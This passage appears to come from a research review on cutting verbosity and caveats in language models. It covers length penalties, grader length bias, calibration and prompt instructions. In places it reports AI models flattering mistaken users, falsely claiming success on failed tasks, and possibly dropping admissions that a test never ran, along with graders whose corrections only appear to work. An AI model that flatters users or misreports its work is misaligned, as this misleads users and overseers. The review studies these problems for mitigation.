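Training with the penalty made the model's answers 17 per cent shorter and the model slightly more confident, but much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

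Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. That is plausible because hedges take up tokens, and the graders tested by Fein and colleagues already marked them down. At λ = 8, a nine-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" incurs a further penalty of 0.72 points. But the experiment measured confidence scores and didn't count hedges, and the 15-point fall in accuracy is much larger than the 4-point rise in confidence. The main problem may have been that the penalty removed words that helped the model work out its answer, with the extra confidence as a side effect.

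A model can also save words by flattering the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour agreeing with a mistaken user over correcting them. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery.

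Corrections to the grader can also appear to work when they don't. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all replies to AlpacaEval requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length dropped from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same request, four of the five graders tended to score shorter ones higher, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. When the corrected graders were used to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one grader.

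They also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The same corrected grader can affect different starting models differently, and testers can find out which effect occurred only by examining the trained models' own replies. None of 30 papers on reducing such biases reported all the evidence needed to establish success.

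Conversely, if a developer corrects graders' preference for certainty, a model might gain reward through length or a candid tone instead, which would fit the complaints about honesty training. Lamparth and colleagues tested only a penalty on length, so this remains a prediction. To test it, a developer could penalise unjustified confidence, then measure the length of the replies and count their honesty markers.

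### Telling a model to drop a habit

Adding an instruction to the prompt requires no training. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested several ways to reduce a pattern that many people associate with AI writing, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." He asked three sizes of Claude to write 72 short texts in Italian, half of them with an added line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. The table gives uses of the pattern per 10,000 words.

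| Type of text | No instruction | With instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The last reduction was not statistically significant. The two larger models stopped using the pattern entirely, while the smallest used it about half as often. This suggests that capable models can drop a verbal habit when told to, though the sample was small.

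Training gave less predictable results. Boggia trained an adapter for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 800 plain rewrites, which reduced the pattern from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words. An earlier adapter, trained with DPO on pairs of emphatic and plain texts, learned to rank the pairs correctly, but its use of the pattern rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Training may therefore not remove a bad habit from a model's writing even when the model or a grader can recognise it.

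Boggia also tried generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest uses, which cut them by about two thirds. Having the model rewrite its own draft removed them completely. Both methods require extra output, so they make little sense for saving sixty tokens. An instruction is much cheaper. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 40-token instruction costs about as much as 8 tokens of output, so it pays for itself if it removes a 60-token caveat from one reply in seven or eight.

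None of these tests measured whether the texts kept their meaning, and "not X but Y" is sometimes a real correction. Boggia therefore recommends matching the rate at which people use the pattern in the same kind of text, which was about 12 to 14 uses per 10,000 words in his Italian samples. Honesty markers could instead fall to zero, and the rate of hedging should depend on how often the model is wrong, regardless of how often people hedge.

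The wording of an instruction therefore matters. "Don't add caveats" could stop a model from admitting that a test never ran, and asking for short answers made many models in the Phare tests worse at correcting false stories. "State any limitation in one sentence, without describing your own honesty" would target the unnecessary words more precisely. Nobody seems to have tested how an instruction like this affects both errors and admissions of limitations.

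Developers can also put this guidance in a document used for training, like Anthropic's constitution. It would then reach every user, including those of applications that don't supply their own instructions. But its effect still depends on how graders apply it, and a Claude grader rated Opus 4.8 highly despite users' complaints about its caveats.

### Comparing the remedies

Only one of these methods improved factual scores and shortened answers in the same experiment, and it trained the model by imitation rather than by rewarding honesty. The table lists the main results, which come from different models and tasks, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

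| Remedy | Errors | Declining to answer | Length | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a number | Accuracy about the same; calibration error 0.37 → 0.03 | Always answers | 21 tokens more, or 157 with the analysis | Ordinary hedges; effect on readers |
| Doubt labels in the reasoning | F1 up by about 5 points | Omits claims instead of declining | Answers 56–63% shorter | Hedges; correct details lost |
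| Separate report | Seldom misses misbehaviour | Not its purpose | Adds a report after the answer | Caveats in the main answer |
| Drift penalty on failures (7B) | False claims of success 27% → 14% of failures | Not its purpose | Not reported | Honesty markers |
| Length penalty | TriviaQA accuracy 56% → 41% | Not reported | 17% shorter | Hedges |
| One-line instruction | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported | Whether the meaning changed |

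A confidence score avoids over-abstention only if the application shows every answer. Even after the training that nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 69 per cent of the time. An application that hid low-confidence answers would therefore hide many correct ones too. Showing the score with each answer would add a few tokens but let readers decide which answers to disregard.
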